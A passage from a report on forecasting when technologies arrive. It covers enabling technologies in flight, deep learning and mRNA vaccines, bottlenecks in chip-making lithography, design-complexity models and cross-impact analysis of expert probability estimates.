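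Langley's failure is a good test of this. His engine produced more than six times as much power per pound as the Wrights', and far more than bird muscle, but his aircraft didn't fly. A forecaster who looked only at engines would have picked Langley over the Wrights. Extra power didn't replace stiff wings or a means of control. But Kokotajlo's claim was about the decade, and he was right, since the Wrights flew nine days after Langley's last attempt. Even a forecast based on Manly's engine of 1901 would have been only two or three years early, which is far better than Wilbur Wright's guess of fifty years.

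A more serious objection is that Kokotajlo already knew when people first flew when he chose the threshold, although he had the idea before he saw the data. Flight also doesn't require matching the power of bird muscle for its weight. In 1977, the *Gossamer Condor* flew a mile-long course powered only by its pilot's pedalling, even though Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle has roughly a tenth of the power of bird muscle for its weight. Lighter materials and very large wings had reduced the power needed. So the level an enabler must reach depends on how good the others are, and a forecaster in 1893 would have had to guess it.

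The data also have weaknesses, since Kokotajlo took his bird figure from one species and based many of his steam engine figures on the weight of the whole locomotive. He thought correcting these problems wouldn't change the overall picture, which is plausible if the aim is only to find the right decade.

Kokotajlo wrote the essay to make a point about AI, comparing the size of a neural network and the length of its training to engine power, and the human brain and a human lifetime to the bird. People often object that brains have some property that AI lacks, such as learning from few examples. Kokotajlo replied that they must also show that advanced AI can't do without the property (in this report's terms, that it is a jointly necessary enabler) and that researchers won't find it soon after networks are large enough. He called the example of flight weak evidence and wanted to see a wider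 study of inventions that have a counterpart in nature.

### Deep learning

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. It became the leading approach to image recognition in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won an annual contest to label photographs. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among a program's five best guesses. Their network was wrong 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

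The main training method, backpropagation, was old. It works out how much each of a network's internal numbers contributed to an error, so that a program can adjust them all. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. By 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues were using it to train networks to read handwritten digits, and the layout of those networks was similar to that of the network that won in 2012.

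Computing power came from graphics processors, chips that draw the images in video games by doing many simple calculations at once. In 2007, the chip maker Nvidia released software that made it much easier to use these chips for other work. The Toronto team trained its network in five or six days on two ordinary gaming graphics cards.

The data came last, in 2009, when Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues presented ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs from the web that paid online workers had sorted by subject. The contest used 1.2 million of them for training, in 1,000 categories. It took until 2012 for a team to combine the parts with such success.

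The Toronto team also used a newer technique, dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't simply memorise the examples. Hinton's group introduced dropout in 2012, and the team found that the network overfitted badly without it. Dropout was therefore the last enabler to arrive, unless it is treated as a refinement that someone would soon have found once the data existed, in which case the last enabler was ImageNet.

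In 2002, a forecaster could have plotted the speed of graphics processors and read the papers on backpropagation, but no trend pointed to ImageNet, which exists because a few researchers decided to build it. The forecaster could also easily have dismissed the training methods, which were already good enough but lacked data and computing power. Most computer vision researchers then preferred other techniques because neural networks had done poorly on difficult images, and a method without enough data and computing power can perform as badly as one that will never work.

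### mRNA vaccines

An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions into the body's cells, which make a harmless piece of a virus that the immune system learns to recognise. Regulators first authorised one for general use, against COVID-19, in December 2020. That vaccine depended on at least four enablers.

- **Modified nucleosides.** Nucleosides are building blocks of RNA. Ordinary RNA made in a laboratory sets off the body's alarm against infection. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported in 2005 that slightly altered building blocks largely avoid this.
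- **Lipid nanoparticles.** These are tiny droplets of fat that protect the RNA and get it into cells. American regulators approved the first RNA drug to use them in August 2018. It treats a rare nerve disease by silencing a gene.
- **A stabilised spike protein.** The protein on the surface of a coronavirus changes shape easily, and the immune system needs to see the shape it has before it enters a cell. In 2017, researchers published a way to hold it in that shape by changing two of its building blocks. They were working on MERS, a related disease.
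- **Fast sequencing.** Designers need the virus's genetic code. Machines that could read one within days were common by about 2010.

By this measure, lipid nanoparticles were the last enabler to arrive, though researchers had been testing them in people for years before the 2018 approval. After that the components were ready, but no company had a strong reason to pay for a large coronavirus vaccine trial. Scientists published the new virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and a volunteer received the first trial dose of Moderna's vaccine 65 days later.

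A third mRNA vaccine offers a partial test of whether all four enablers were necessary. The German company CureVac used lipid nanoparticles and the stabilised spike, but not modified nucleosides. Its vaccine prevented 48% of COVID-19 cases in its main trial, compared with about 95% for the two successful mRNA vaccines in theirs. CureVac also used a smaller dose and ran its trial when newer variants were spreading, so the missing enabler may explain only part of the difference. Modified nucleosides may have been necessary for a very good vaccine but not for a mediocre one. Whether they count as an enabler would then depend on the level of performance the forecast specifies.

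A forecaster in 2010 could have known about modified nucleosides and seen the cost of sequencing falling rapidly. The signs for lipid nanoparticles were discouraging. The drug company Roche abandoned gene-silencing drugs that year, partly because delivering them into cells was so hard. The stabilised spike was harder still to foresee, because researchers didn't show the value of stabilising a viral protein for a vaccine until 2013, with a different virus. Nobody could have known that a pandemic would begin within ten years and lead to funding for the final steps.

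### Were the enablers independent?

The table gives the approximate dates again, with the main purpose for which people developed each enabler.

| Technology | Enabler | Good enough by about | Mainly developed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight (1903) | Engine | 1901 | Motor cars, then flight |
| | Lift | 1902 | Flight |
| | Control | 1902 | Flight |
| Deep learning (2012) | Training methods | 1989 | Neural networks |
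| | Graphics processors | 2007 | Video games |
| | Large labelled dataset | 2009 | Image recognition |
| mRNA vaccine (2020) | Modified nucleosides | 2005 | RNA medicines in general |
| | Fast sequencing | 2010 | Genetics in general |
| | Stabilised spike | 2017 | Vaccines against other viruses |
| | Lipid nanoparticles | 2018 | Gene-silencing drugs |

Many of these enablers matured for reasons that had little to do with the final technology. People bought graphics cards to play games, for example, so a slow year in image recognition wouldn't have slowed the development of the chips. To that extent, the enablers' arrival dates were close to independent.

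Progress on the other enablers created demand for the missing one, and this mattered most near the end. Balzer based Langley's engine on one he had made for a car in 1894, but Langley's project paid for the increase from 8 to 52 horsepower. The Wrights built their engine only once they could control a glider. People work harder on a part when it is the only one missing, so the last enabler arrives sooner than its earlier rate of progress would suggest. A forecaster who treats the enablers as independent would predict too late a date.

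A forecast that allows no time to assemble the enablers errs in the other direction, by being too early. After the last enabler was ready, it took about one year to achieve flight, two years to produce a vaccine and three years to win the image contest. Such a forecast would have been early by that much. In the earlier example of three enablers, a correlation of 0.5 shifted the average date by only 1.2 years, so assembly time can matter as much as correlation.

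Enablers can also become more dependent on each other after the first success. Since 2012, companies have designed chips specifically for neural networks, and the same investors pay for chips, data and research. The enablers of deep learning were probably much less correlated before 2012 than the enablers of advanced AI are now.

### Two attempts to count the enablers

These three cases were chosen because they are famous, so they can't show what is typical. In the 1960s, two American government agencies tried to be more systematic by choosing a set of innovations and tracing the research behind each one.

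The Department of Defense wanted to know whether its research spending had paid off. In *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 recent pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a radar, a transport aircraft and a howitzer. The teams chose examples that represented the main types of equipment and, where possible, had a comparable predecessor. They looked for anything the predecessor had lacked and traced it back to particular "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it.

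The report documents 710 events and estimates that a more thorough search would have found two or three times as many. For most of the systems, it found signs of 100 to 150 contributions since 1945. One event, or a few, rarely accounted for much of the improvement. The report gives the example of the transistor, which would have been of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the other electronic parts had stayed large, heavy and unreliable.

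The number of enablers identified for a technology depends on who counts them. Two teams studied the same torpedo separately, and one found almost 40% more events than the other. A forecaster who assigned a probability to each enabler and multiplied them together would get very different answers from the two lists.

Project Hindsight also found that experts were poor judges of whether the enablers were ready. In at least three cases (the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 transport aircraft), development began after assurances that the necessary knowledge already existed, but the dates of the events showed otherwise. About 41% of the events for Lance, and 60% of those for the Minuteman II missile, came after development had started. The report attributes the misjudgments to engineers extrapolating from their experience, which they have to do further for more advanced systems. Projects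 that first went through a period of advanced development had only about a third as many unsolved problems when full engineering began.

The funding figures provide a rough test of whether the enablers developed independently. Between 1945 and 1963, the Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion. The Department paid directly for 85% of the events, and defence companies paid for another 9%. If weapons had drawn on all this research equally, nearly 40% of the events would have come from the $6 billion. In 61% of cases, the researchers had been working on the needs of a specific system. Demand for weapons had evidently driven the development of most of the enablers together. However, the investigators were mostly Department employees and may have found it easier to trace work that the Department had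 paid for.

They classed only 9% of the events as science and the rest as technology. This finding was unwelcome to the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research. Its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES, 1968), followed five innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a chemical technique for trapping unstable molecules. It found that all five originated in "nonmission" research, which is done to gain knowledge rather than for a particular use.

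The investigators traced about 340 events, some from as far back as the 1850s. About 70% were nonmission research, which was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation. For ferrites, the events ran from work on crystals in 1895 to computers in the early 1950s.

These figures suggest that a forecaster looking ten years ahead could have read most of the relevant science, but that much of the targeted research had not yet been done. By then, about 85% of the nonmission events had already happened, but only about 62% of the "mission-oriented" ones, where researchers had a particular use in mind.

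The two studies disagreed largely because they counted different things. Project Hindsight identified what made an improved weapon better than the previous model, and seldom looked back beyond 1945. Its comparison excluded any older discovery that both models relied on, however essential. TRACES examined the origins of entirely new civilian products, with no limit on how far back to look, and stopped counting when the innovation appeared. Hindsight kept counting during development, when most of the work is engineering. The studies also used different categories, so the same experiment could count as technology in one and nonmission research in the other.

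Each agency reached the conclusion that favoured its own budget. Lane (2023), in *H – Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, takes the Department's side, arguing that the Foundation used "very unscientific studies" to discredit an objective analysis. But Hindsight's short time frame would have left out most old science regardless of motive. A forecaster can accept both findings, because the scientific basis of a technology may be decades old while dozens of smaller enablers are still missing. Money and demand are more likely to speed up the smaller ones.

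### Histories of the technologies that arrived

Both studies, like the three cases above, cover technologies that succeeded, so they are a poor guide to how often the last enabler fails to appear.

Among 100 hypothetical technologies that each need two enablers like the scanner and the theory in the earlier example, 25 will have both by 2040 if the enablers are independent, and 40 will if the enablers share funders. In both cases, historians who study only the successes will find that every technology with one enabler also had the other. They might conclude that the second enabler reliably follows the first, when the true chance is 50% if the enablers are independent and 80% if they share funders. To tell the two cases apart, the historians would need to count the technologies that have only one enabler.

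The same selection makes delays look short. If the last enabler arrives after five years for some technologies and after a hundred for others, a history written after thirty years will include only the short delays. Kokotajlo's "few years" to work out the remaining details of flight comes from a case where the technology did arrive.

Project Hindsight acknowledged that it had studied only successes and had no control group. It also gave the Navaho missile as an example of how hard failures are to classify. Navaho never entered service, but work on its guidance and engines produced a great deal of technology that other weapons used. A history of the weapons that did enter service would record those enablers but not the missile's failure. To estimate the chance that a final enabler never comes, forecasters need cases where people expected a technology and the missing part is known, such as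 the chip-making tools that manufacturers paid for and never used in production.

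## How bottleneck research explains delay

Historians of technology have described many cases, like the Wrights' engine, in which people start working on whichever part of a system is holding up the rest. This makes the arrival times of enabling technologies depend on one another, even when their technical problems have nothing in common.

### Effort moves to the part that lags

In the American machine tool industry, one improvement often had to wait for another. Nathan Rosenberg, in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963), described "imbalances" in which better machines were of little use until drills and cutting materials improved too. The machines could also lag behind the tools. Around 1900, a new steel let cutting tools run much faster, but existing machines couldn't withstand the strain, so manufacturers redesigned them.

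The historian Thomas Hughes called the lagging part a *reverse salient*, by analogy with a stretch of an advancing front line that has fallen behind. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) gives the example of the ship's compass. In the nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and later added electric motors, and both disturbed the magnetic compass. Guns were also gaining range, so the same compass error caused a bigger miss. Elmer Sperry and other inventors, funded by an arms race, concentrated on this problem. By the eve of the First World War they had introduced the gyrocompass, which relies on the Earth's rotation instead of magnetism.

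The magnetic compass worked well enough in wooden ships but less well in metal ones. An enabling technology that already exists can become inadequate when other parts of the system change, and a forecaster who has stopped tracking it will miss the new delay.

A simple example shows how shifting effort creates correlation. Suppose a technology needs a scanner and a theory, with one team working on each. Each job would take one team either 5 or 15 years with equal probability, independently of the other job. If the teams never help each other, the technology takes 12.5 years on average, because there is a 75% chance that at least one job takes 15 years.

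Now suppose the team that finishes first joins the other and doubles its speed. When only one job is slow, which happens half the time, the technology arrives after 10 years instead of 15, and the overall average falls to 10 years. The correlation between the two arrival times is now 0.64, although the difficulties of the two jobs are still unrelated. A forecaster who assumed independence would predict a date 2.5 years too late.

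The size of this effect depends on how useful the extra help is. Money moves between fields more easily than expertise does, and a team of theorists may be unable to speed up work on a microscope. If the second team contributes nothing, the average stays at 12.5 years.

Sometimes extra effort doesn't fix the lagging part. Thomas Edison's electricity system used low-voltage direct current, which was expensive to send over long distances. *Dynamics of reverse salience as technological performance gap* (Dedehayir and Mäkinen, 2008) recounts from Hughes's work that Edison reduced the cost with a three-wire design, but that a rival system using alternating current solved the problem.

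It can also be hard to tell whether a lagging part is a bottleneck. Dedehayir and Mäkinen compared computer games with the processors available between 1996 and 2006. Games trailed throughout, by as much as 2,300 megahertz of processor speed, and they fell further behind graphics chips over time. Dedehayir and Mäkinen call games the reverse salient. But game developers want to sell to people with older computers, so the gap may have been a commercial choice. Showing that games were a bottleneck would require evidence that more demanding games would have made the whole system better.

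### Ten generations of chip-making tools

The most detailed test of these ideas comes from *lithography*, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. A machine shines light through a patterned plate, the *mask*, onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, the *resist*. Finer patterns allow more circuits on each chip. In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, Adner and Kapoor (2016) studied all ten cases between 1972 and 2009 in which a new generation of lithography machines went on sale and competed with the dominant one.

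Customers wanted finer patterns, and each new machine could print finer ones than its rival when it was first sold. Yet some took over within two years and others never did. To find out why, Adner and Kapoor interviewed 32 industry experts, most with more than 20 years' experience, and collected sales figures and technical specifications.

They distinguished between *components*, which the toolmaker builds into the machine, and *complements*, which the customer has to add. For lithography machines, the main components are the energy source and the lens, and the main complements are the mask and the resist. A customer can't use a lithography machine without a suitable resist, just as a photographer can't use a film camera without suitable film.

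Adner and Kapoor rated two things in each case as high or low. The *emergence challenge* was the difficulty of developing a mask and resist for the new machine. They counted articles about such problems in the trade journal *Solid State Technology* and rated any count above the average of 4.6 as high. The *extension opportunity* was the scope for improving the old machine, which they measured by how much finer its patterns became after the new one went on sale. They measured the pace of change as the time from the new machine's first commercial sale to the year its market share overtook the old one's.

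Adner and Kapoor predicted that a new machine would replace an old one fastest when its complements were easy to develop and the old machine had little room to improve. Replacement would be slowest when the complements were hard to develop and the old machine could still improve. If the complements were easy but the old machine could still improve, the two would compete for some time and the pace would be intermediate. If the complements were hard and the old machine had little room to improve, very little would happen until the complements were ready, and then the new machine would take over quickly.

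| New machine | Old machine | Emergence challenge | Extension opportunity | Years to dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Contact | Low | Low | 2 |
| Projection | Proximity | Low | Low | 2 |
| G-line | Projection | Low | Low | 5 |
| 193 nm immersion | 193 nm | Low | Low | 4 |
| I-line | G-line | Low | High | 7 |
| 248 nm | I-line | High | High | 11 |
| 193 nm | 248 nm | High | High | 11 |
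| 157 nm | 193 nm | High | High | Never |
| Electron beam | Projection | High | Low | Never |
| X-ray | Projection | High | Low | Never |

The numbers in the names are wavelengths of light in nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns, but they often need new materials.

Adner and Kapoor conclude that all ten cases fit their predictions, and eight clearly do. The other two, electron-beam and X-ray machines, were delayed as predicted, but the sudden takeover never followed because G-line machines replaced the old projection machines first. Electron-beam machines could also take up to ten hours to pattern a single wafer, a problem unrelated to complements.

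The 248 nm machine shows how a complement can cause a long delay. It went on sale in 1988, but existing resists didn't absorb enough of its light. Chemists needed a resist that would react strongly where the light fell but not next to it. Conference papers on the problem peaked in 1994, six years after the first sale. As the number of papers fell, sales took off, and the machine became dominant 11 years after its launch.

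Meanwhile, the old I-line machine kept improving. The finest detail a machine can print is

resolution = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) is a number that rises with the size of the lens, and k₁ depends mainly on the mask and resist. A smaller result is better. If nothing else had changed, moving from I-line's 365 nm light to 248 nm would have improved the resolution from 500 nm to 340 nm. But a new type of mask brought the I-line machine itself to 350 nm. The new machine then had to do much better than its designers might have expected when they began.

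### Two ways to respond to a delay

Spillover from work on a new machine sometimes delayed that machine by improving the one it had to replace. Research on lens materials for the 157 nm machine, for instance, also produced better lenses for the 193 nm one.

Chip makers also moved money away from machines that were late. In the industry's shared 1991 roadmap, 248 nm machines were expected to reach their resolution limit of 250 nm in 1996, when 193 nm machines would take over. The resist for the 193 nm machines was late, so companies put more effort into the 248 nm ones. Later roadmaps lowered the expected limit to 150 nm and then 130 nm, which the 248 nm machines reached in 2001.

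Hughes's inventors rushed to fix the part that was holding back the larger system. The chip makers also wanted to keep a larger system moving, but they had an alternative, so they partly worked around the lagging part. A late enabler therefore attracts help when there is no other way to reach the goal, which brings the technology's arrival forward. When there is another way, the enabler may lose funding, which can delay the technology or prevent it.

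### How strong is the lithography evidence?

The difficulty of the complements separates the fast cases from the slow ones. All five machines with a low emergence challenge became dominant within seven years, while the other five took 11 years or failed. If the ratings were unrelated to speed, the chance of a split this clean would be 1 in 252.

However, the ratings weren't independent of the outcome. Adner and Kapoor counted articles published up to five years after each machine went on sale, and engineers have more to write about when a machine is stuck. Their measure of extension has a similar problem. Improvement in the old technology can delay its replacement, but as the roadmaps show, a delay also gives the old technology longer to improve. The experts agreed with the ratings, but they also knew which machines had succeeded.

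Dividing cases into high and low also hides differences within each group. G-line machines count as having a low emergence challenge even though they needed a new kind of resist. The evidence that the old machine's improvement matters separately comes mainly from the I-line machine, which took seven years despite having easy complements. The other four machines with easy complements took two to five years.

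Adner and Kapoor deliberately studied a single industry, lithography, where customers wanted the same thing throughout, so changes in taste can't explain the results. But few industries have such steady demand or such detailed shared plans, so delays in others may differ in length.

Their 2011 draft did include a forecast outside the industry, that fully electric cars would probably displace their rivals slowly because charging stations were scarce and petrol cars were still improving. By 2025, electric cars still made up well under half of new car sales worldwide, so the forecast has held up so far.

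Even the lithography industry's detailed roadmaps were poor forecasts. Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton that they typically expected new machines to reach the mainstream in three to five years. More often than not, the machines took about twice as long, and many never became mainstream.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

The next major generation was later still. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, less than a tenth of the 193 nm used before. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses, and the mask has to be a mirror too.

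The Japanese engineer Hiroo Kinoshita reported the first extreme ultraviolet (EUV) images in 1986. When an American group led by Intel showed a prototype machine in 2001, its backers expected chip makers to use the technology in production by about 2005. That date slipped repeatedly. Samsung announced its first production with EUV in October 2018, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC followed in 2019.

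Three problems caused most of the concern.

- **The light source.** The machine makes its light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. The first pre-production machines, which the Dutch company ASML began shipping in 2010, had sources that delivered roughly 10 watts. Chip makers needed about 250 watts to process wafers fast enough to make a profit.
- **The resist.** A more sensitive resist needs less light, so it can partly make up for a weak source. But with less light, random variation makes the edges of the pattern rougher.
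- **The mask.** A tiny defect in its many reflective layers can ruin every chip printed from it. Masks also need protection from dust, and the usual transparent cover would absorb most of the light.

Engineers changed their view of the most urgent problem several times, but sufficient light-source power was the last essential requirement to be met. ASML demonstrated 250 watts in 2017, and production began the following year. Chip makers started with improved versions of existing resists. Good dust covers for the masks were useful but not necessary for the first products, and chip makers initially worked without them.

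Companies did invest in the lagging part. Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed in 2012 to invest in ASML and help pay for its research, and in 2013 ASML bought Cymer, which made the light source. But chip makers also kept improving the old technology. They used 193 nm immersion machines to print a single layer in several steps with different masks, which was expensive but let them wait.

This case only partly supports Adner and Kapoor. As they predict, the resist and mask were hard to develop, the old machines had room to improve, and the change was slow. But the light source is a component of the machine, and they assume that the toolmaker has solved its own problems by the time of the first sale. ASML sold EUV machines years before the source was powerful enough. The source was the last enabler to arrive, and a forecaster who looked only at complements would have missed it.

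### Why tightly linked designs improve slowly

The lithography cases are about whole machines and the products used with them. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) applied similar reasoning to the parts inside a technology, using a mathematical model to try to explain why some technologies get cheaper much faster than others.

In their model, the cost of a technology is the sum of the costs of its components. Changing one component also changes the costs of others that depend on it, as a heavier engine may require stronger brakes. Each attempt at improvement has four steps:

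1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the cluster of components that a change to it would affect, including itself.
3. Draw a new random cost for each component in the cluster.
4. Keep the changes only if the cluster's total cost has fallen.

Suppose that changing a component affects only that component, and that each attempt gives it a new cost equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. When its cost has fallen to 10% of the maximum, one attempt in ten will lower it further. Now suppose that each attempt changes three components at once, each already at 10% of its maximum. The attempt succeeds only if the three new costs add up to less than the old total, and the chance of that is 0.3³/6, or about one in 220. Each further halving of cost halves the chance of success for the single component, but divides it by eight for the cluster of three.

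After many attempts, cost falls in proportion to

(number of attempts)^(−α), where α = 1/(γ × d\*)

γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. The *design complexity*, d\*, is the size of each cluster when all clusters are the same size. The table compares two designs with γ = 1.

| | d\* = 1 | d\* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost after the number of attempts doubles | 50% | 79% |
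| Total attempts needed to halve the cost | 2 times as many | 8 times as many |
| Total attempts needed to cut the cost to a tenth | 10 times as many | 1,000 times as many |

If engineers have worked on both designs for ten years and continue at the same pace, halving the cost will take ten more years for the first design and 70 for the second. McNerney and colleagues note that the cost of many real technologies falls to about 80% of its previous level when total production doubles. The model gives this result when γ × d\* is 3, but other models could also produce it.

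The number of components doesn't affect the long-run rate of improvement, although having more of them makes the slow initial phase longer. This is consistent with the earlier result that extra necessary enablers delay a technology, because the two models measure different things. In this one, a poor component makes the whole more expensive but doesn't stop it from working. A forecaster could connect the models by defining arrival as the date when the total cost falls below some affordable level.

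Bottlenecks appear when clusters differ in size. A component may belong to several clusters, and the smallest usually offers the easiest way to improve it. The component whose smallest cluster is largest improves most slowly, and that cluster's size is d\*. This component eventually makes up most of the total cost. If only one component is this slow, the total cost stays flat for long periods and then drops sharply when an attempt succeeds. If several components are equally slow, their separate drops average out and progress looks steady.

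The model leaves out much of what engineers do. They learn from earlier attempts instead of guessing at random, and they can redesign a product so that its parts affect one another less. McNerney and colleagues proposed ways to test the model but didn't carry them out.

Basnet and Magee (2017) tested the main prediction of *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* on 27 technologies, whose performance had improved by between 3% and 65% a year. They couldn't get diagrams of how each technology's parts were linked, so they looked for signs of these links in about 100 highly cited patents per technology. They counted occurrences of six terms, such as "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome", that inventors often use when a change in one part causes trouble elsewhere.

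Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so the word count accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates. In 20 randomly chosen groups of 14 technologies, the correlation was always between 0.41 and 0.81.

This supports the idea that links between parts slow progress, but it doesn't test the formula for α, because the word count can't show whether d\* is 1 or 3. The counts may also be affected by differences in how patent writers in each field write. Aircraft and milling machines had some of the highest counts and medical scanners some of the lowest, which could partly reflect the different habits of mechanical and electronics engineers.

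### Why a stalled trend is a poor guide

In 1994, a forecaster extrapolating from six years of disappointing sales might have predicted that the 248 nm machine would fail, but it became dominant five years later. X-ray machines also sold poorly at first, and their sales never improved. A forecaster couldn't distinguish the two cases from sales figures alone, because low sales in both were mainly a sign that a complement was missing. The forecaster also needed to know how close chemists were to a working resist.

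Forecasters who look only at the new machine make the opposite error and expect it too soon. Each new machine could already print finer patterns than its rival, which helps explain why the roadmaps were so optimistic. A technology can therefore seem imminent to forecasters who measure its laboratory performance, even when its low use makes it look hopeless to others.

Studying bottlenecks is more useful for ruling out early dates than for predicting exactly when a technology will arrive. Adner and Kapoor give the example of hydrogen fuel cell cars. If a network of hydrogen filling stations is decades away, it makes little difference whether the fuel cell takes four years or eight. But the filling stations may be decades away partly because there are so few cars to use them. Before relying on that estimate, a forecaster should ask how much sooner the stations would come if a cheap fuel cell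 were already on sale.

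## Asking experts how one advance changes the odds of another

In *cross-impact analysis*, experts estimate how one event would affect another for every pair of events on a list. For example, they might estimate how much sooner filling stations would come if a cheap fuel cell were on sale. The method grew out of a card game called *Future*, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer designed in the mid-1960s as a promotional gift for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company. Gordon (1994) explains in *Cross-Impact Method* that each card described a possible event and its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how the event changed the chances of others.

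In 1968, Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, turned the game into a computer program, with these steps:

1. List the events and estimate each one's chance of happening by a chosen year.
2. For each pair, estimate whether the first event would help or hinder the second, and how strongly.
3. Pick an event at random and draw a random number to decide whether it happens.
4. If it happens, adjust the probabilities of the other events.
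5. Continue until every event is decided, then repeat the whole process 1,000 times.

The share of runs in which an event happens is its revised probability. Their adjustment rule, slightly rearranged, was

new P = P + e × P × (1 − P), where e = ±S × (t − tₘ)/t

S is the strength of the effect, from 0 to 1, and the sign is positive if the first event makes the second more likely. The forecast covers t years and the first event happens after tₘ years, so an early first event has more effect than a late one.

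Gordon and Hayward tried the program on a past decision, the deployment of the Minuteman missile, and on the future of transport. Among the future modes of transport, fast underground trains had the largest increase in probability when the program accounted for the other events. But they had supplied all the estimates themselves, so the program only worked out what their assumptions implied.

They had chosen the rule largely for convenience, and it limits how much one event can affect another. Under the rule, one event can raise another's 20% chance to at most 36%. Selwyn Enzer, another early developer of the method, used *odds* instead, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 20% chance is odds of 0.25. If another event multiplies those odds by 20, they become 5, which is a probability of 83%.

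### What the answers must satisfy

Suppose a scanner has a 50% chance of being ready by 2040 and a theory for reading its scans has a 40% chance. An expert thinks the theory's chance would be 70% if the scanner were ready. The chance of having both is then 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%, compared with 20% if the two were independent.

These answers also determine the theory's chance of being ready without the scanner. The theory is ready in 40 of 100 futures, and 35 of those include the scanner. The other five are among the 50 futures without the scanner, so the chance is 10%.

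If the expert had said 90% instead of 70%, both would be ready in 45 futures, although the theory is ready in only 40. The answers would be *incoherent*, meaning that no set of probabilities could satisfy them all. For any two events A and B,

(P(A) + P(B) − 1)/P(A) ≤ P(B given A) ≤ P(B)/P(A)

and a probability also can't fall below zero. Here the upper limit is 0.4/0.5, or 80%. An expert who insists on 90% must raise the theory's overall chance to at least 45% or lower the scanner's. Gordon considered this kind of correction one of the method's main benefits, because experts learn something about their own beliefs.

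The 1968 program left the other probabilities unchanged when an event failed to happen. In this example, the theory's chance would stay at 40% without a scanner instead of falling to 10%. Whenever the program determined the scanner's outcome first, the theory's overall chance would be 55%. If the expert's 40% already allowed for the possibility of a scanner, the program would count the scanner's help twice and make the forecast too optimistic. Later versions also adjust the odds after failures.

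### Cause, correlation and order

Answers can pass this test and still contradict each other. In one of Gordon's own examples, computers have a 25% chance of taking over much of chemical research, and returns on conventional research have a 20% chance of declining. Declining returns would raise the chance of a switch to computers to 50%, but a switch to computers would lower the chance of declining returns to 5%.

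This is reasonable as a causal explanation, since poor returns push companies towards computers, which then relieve the problem. But the first answer implies a 10% chance that both events happen (0.20 × 0.50), and the second implies 1.25% (0.25 × 0.05). The two answers can't both be right, because an ordinary conditional probability doesn't depend on which event came first.

Mitchell and Tydeman, two later critics, reported that such questions often confused participants, who commonly took them to mean "if A happened first, how likely is B?" Specialists also describe the method differently. Gordon thought it forced attention to chains of causes. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) recommends the method to developers of artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across most mental work), but says that it establishes correlations and that finding causes requires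 a different technique.

Another problem is that the simulation decides events in random order. When Gordon made the switch to computers certain, the chance of declining returns fell only to 13%, not the 5% in his table, probably because about half the runs decided the returns before the computers. For enablers, a forecaster should ask about a stated order or make clear that order doesn't matter. Gordon and Hayward partly dealt with this problem by having their program decide necessary predecessors first.

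### Too many questions, and still not enough

With n events, experts must answer n² − n questions about how one event would affect another, which means 90 questions for ten events and 1,560 for 40. Gordon wrote that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high." He also acknowledged that nobody had proved people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than ordinary ones.

Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation pointed out in the early 1970s that even a complete set of answers about pairs of events doesn't determine the chance that three or more events all happen. Murray Turoff's 1972 version of the method built a scenario by assuming that every event with a probability of at least 50% would happen. Such a scenario can make an unlikely combination look like the expected one, because three events with a 60% chance each may have only a 22% chance of all happening, as in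 GAO's example of the house tests.

Still, answers about pairs can narrow the range a great deal. Suppose a scanner, a theory and a computer each have a 50% chance of being ready by 2040. With only those figures, the chance of having all three could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. But if experts add that any one of them being ready would give each of the others an 80% chance, the range is much smaller. Of 100 possible futures, 50 have the scanner. Of those 50, 40 have the theory and 40 have the computer, so at least 30 and at most 40 have both, which puts the joint chance between 30% and 40%.

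Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, proposed using bounds like these instead of random simulation. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2022), in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, extended the idea to safety decisions, such as whether a nuclear waste store is acceptable. Their method turns each expert statement into a constraint on the probabilities of the possible scenarios, then computes the lowest and highest risk that the constraints allow.

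A forecaster should use the matrix only for the enablers and calculate the technology's chance from theirs, because multiplying odds works poorly for a technology that needs all of them. If three independent enablers each have a 50% chance, and the technology is certain once all three are ready, its chance is 12.5%. When one enabler arrives, that chance doubles to 25%, so the odds rise from 1/7 to 1/3, a multiplier of 7/3. Applying this multiplier once for each enabler gives a probability of only 64% when all three are ready, although it should be 100%.

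### Repairing contradictory answers

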